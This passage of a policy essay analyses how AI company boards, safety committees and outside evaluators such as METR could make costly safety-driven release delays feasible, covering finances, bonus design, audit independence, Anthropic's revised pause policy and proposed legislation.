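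Suppose the extra work would cut the chance of a cyberattack causing $100 billion of damage from 5% to 1%. On average, it would prevent $4 billion of damage, which is more than the lost revenue. But if the company had to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay would save it just $400 million on average. The directors of a public benefit corporation can take the other $3.6 billion into account, though they would still have to deal with the lenders.

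The board could have made this decision much easier a year earlier. With another $1 billion in cash, the company would have ended the delay with $2.5 billion, safely above the limit. At an assumed 3% after interest, holding the extra cash would have cost $30 million a year, or 1% of the revenue lost in the delay. The board could also have negotiated a later start date for some of the computing capacity.

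The bonuses are easy to fix too. The board could lower the revenue target by $3 billion whenever its safety committee orders a 90-day delay, so that executives would still earn their bonuses if revenue reached $20 billion. The committee, not the executives, should decide whether to delay, because executives who were about to miss their target through weak sales would have a reason to claim there was a safety problem.

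Anthropic is in a stronger financial position than this invented company. According to Mowshowitz, it had about $131 billion on hand before its shares were listed. If its roughly $800 billion in computing commitments were spread evenly over ten years, it would owe $20 billion a quarter and could cover those payments for more than a year without revenue. The real payments may be less even, and the company has other bills, but a single 90-day delay to one model probably wouldn't ruin it. Competition therefore seems a bigger obstacle to pausing than cash.

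### Can checks become paperwork?

Schuett warns that staff may follow a safety policy superficially, since concluding that a model isn't safe enough would be very expensive. Auditors could do the same and check only that every form is signed.

Anthropic's review of its own compliance in 2024 shows both the risk and the value of such checks. Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late, which hardly mattered. It also found that some tests had left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step, so they may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic thought the danger was small, but directors need to know about such gaps when they read that a model passed.

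Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sensible, so it could easily become routine. METR's reviews are harder to dismiss as paperwork because they assess Anthropic's reasoning, which METR found inadequate in May. But because these reviews came after Anthropic had made its decisions, they are better evidence of METR's candor than of its power to change a release.

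### Who pays the evaluators?

An evaluator that upsets a developer may lose access and any fees the developer pays. METR is a non-profit that asks the public for donations, so losing access is probably its main concern. Its published criticism suggests that this concern hasn't silenced it, although outsiders can't see what it decided not to write.

Anthropic and Accenture, a large consultancy, each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers for their income. Accenture is big enough to meet the second condition, but a company investing $1 billion in a partnership has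 a good reason to keep it going. Anthropic says there is no settled system for paying independent evaluators.

Financial auditing offers a partial solution. Companies pay the auditors who examine them, but American law makes a listed company's audit committee, not its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor and setting the fee. A safety committee could hire and pay evaluators in the same way, and could give them a fixed term so that one critical report wouldn't end the contract. This would protect evaluators from the chief executive, but not from a board that didn't want to hear bad news.

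### Losing the lead

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for more capable models. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. The current policy leaves it free to pause, but commits it to delaying highly capable models only when it has a clear lead over all its competitors, or when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It has not promised to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival.

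Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes to weaker models, is some evidence for its concern. But the harm from a pause depends heavily on how long it lasts. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer and still released Astra. Two weeks is about an eighth of the usual gap between major models, while 90 days is most of it. One short pause by a leading company is therefore weak evidence of how much harm a long one would do.

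A company can also delay a release while its researchers keep working on the next model. A rival might then gain customers without gaining much of a technical lead. But delaying a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing.

The argument about careless rivals also depends on how close and how careless those rivals are. Directors would normally get that information from managers who want to launch. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see inside other developers, so they can check only part of the argument. Similar evaluators at every large developer could compare safeguards without passing on trade secrets, and a law could require all the developers to wait for the same tests.

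In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for legislation and writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Until a law requires developers to hold models back, each board has to decide how much of its lead over competitors it would give up to fix a dangerous fault. Directors will find it easier to agree on this before a launch date, a computing bill and a bonus are at stake.
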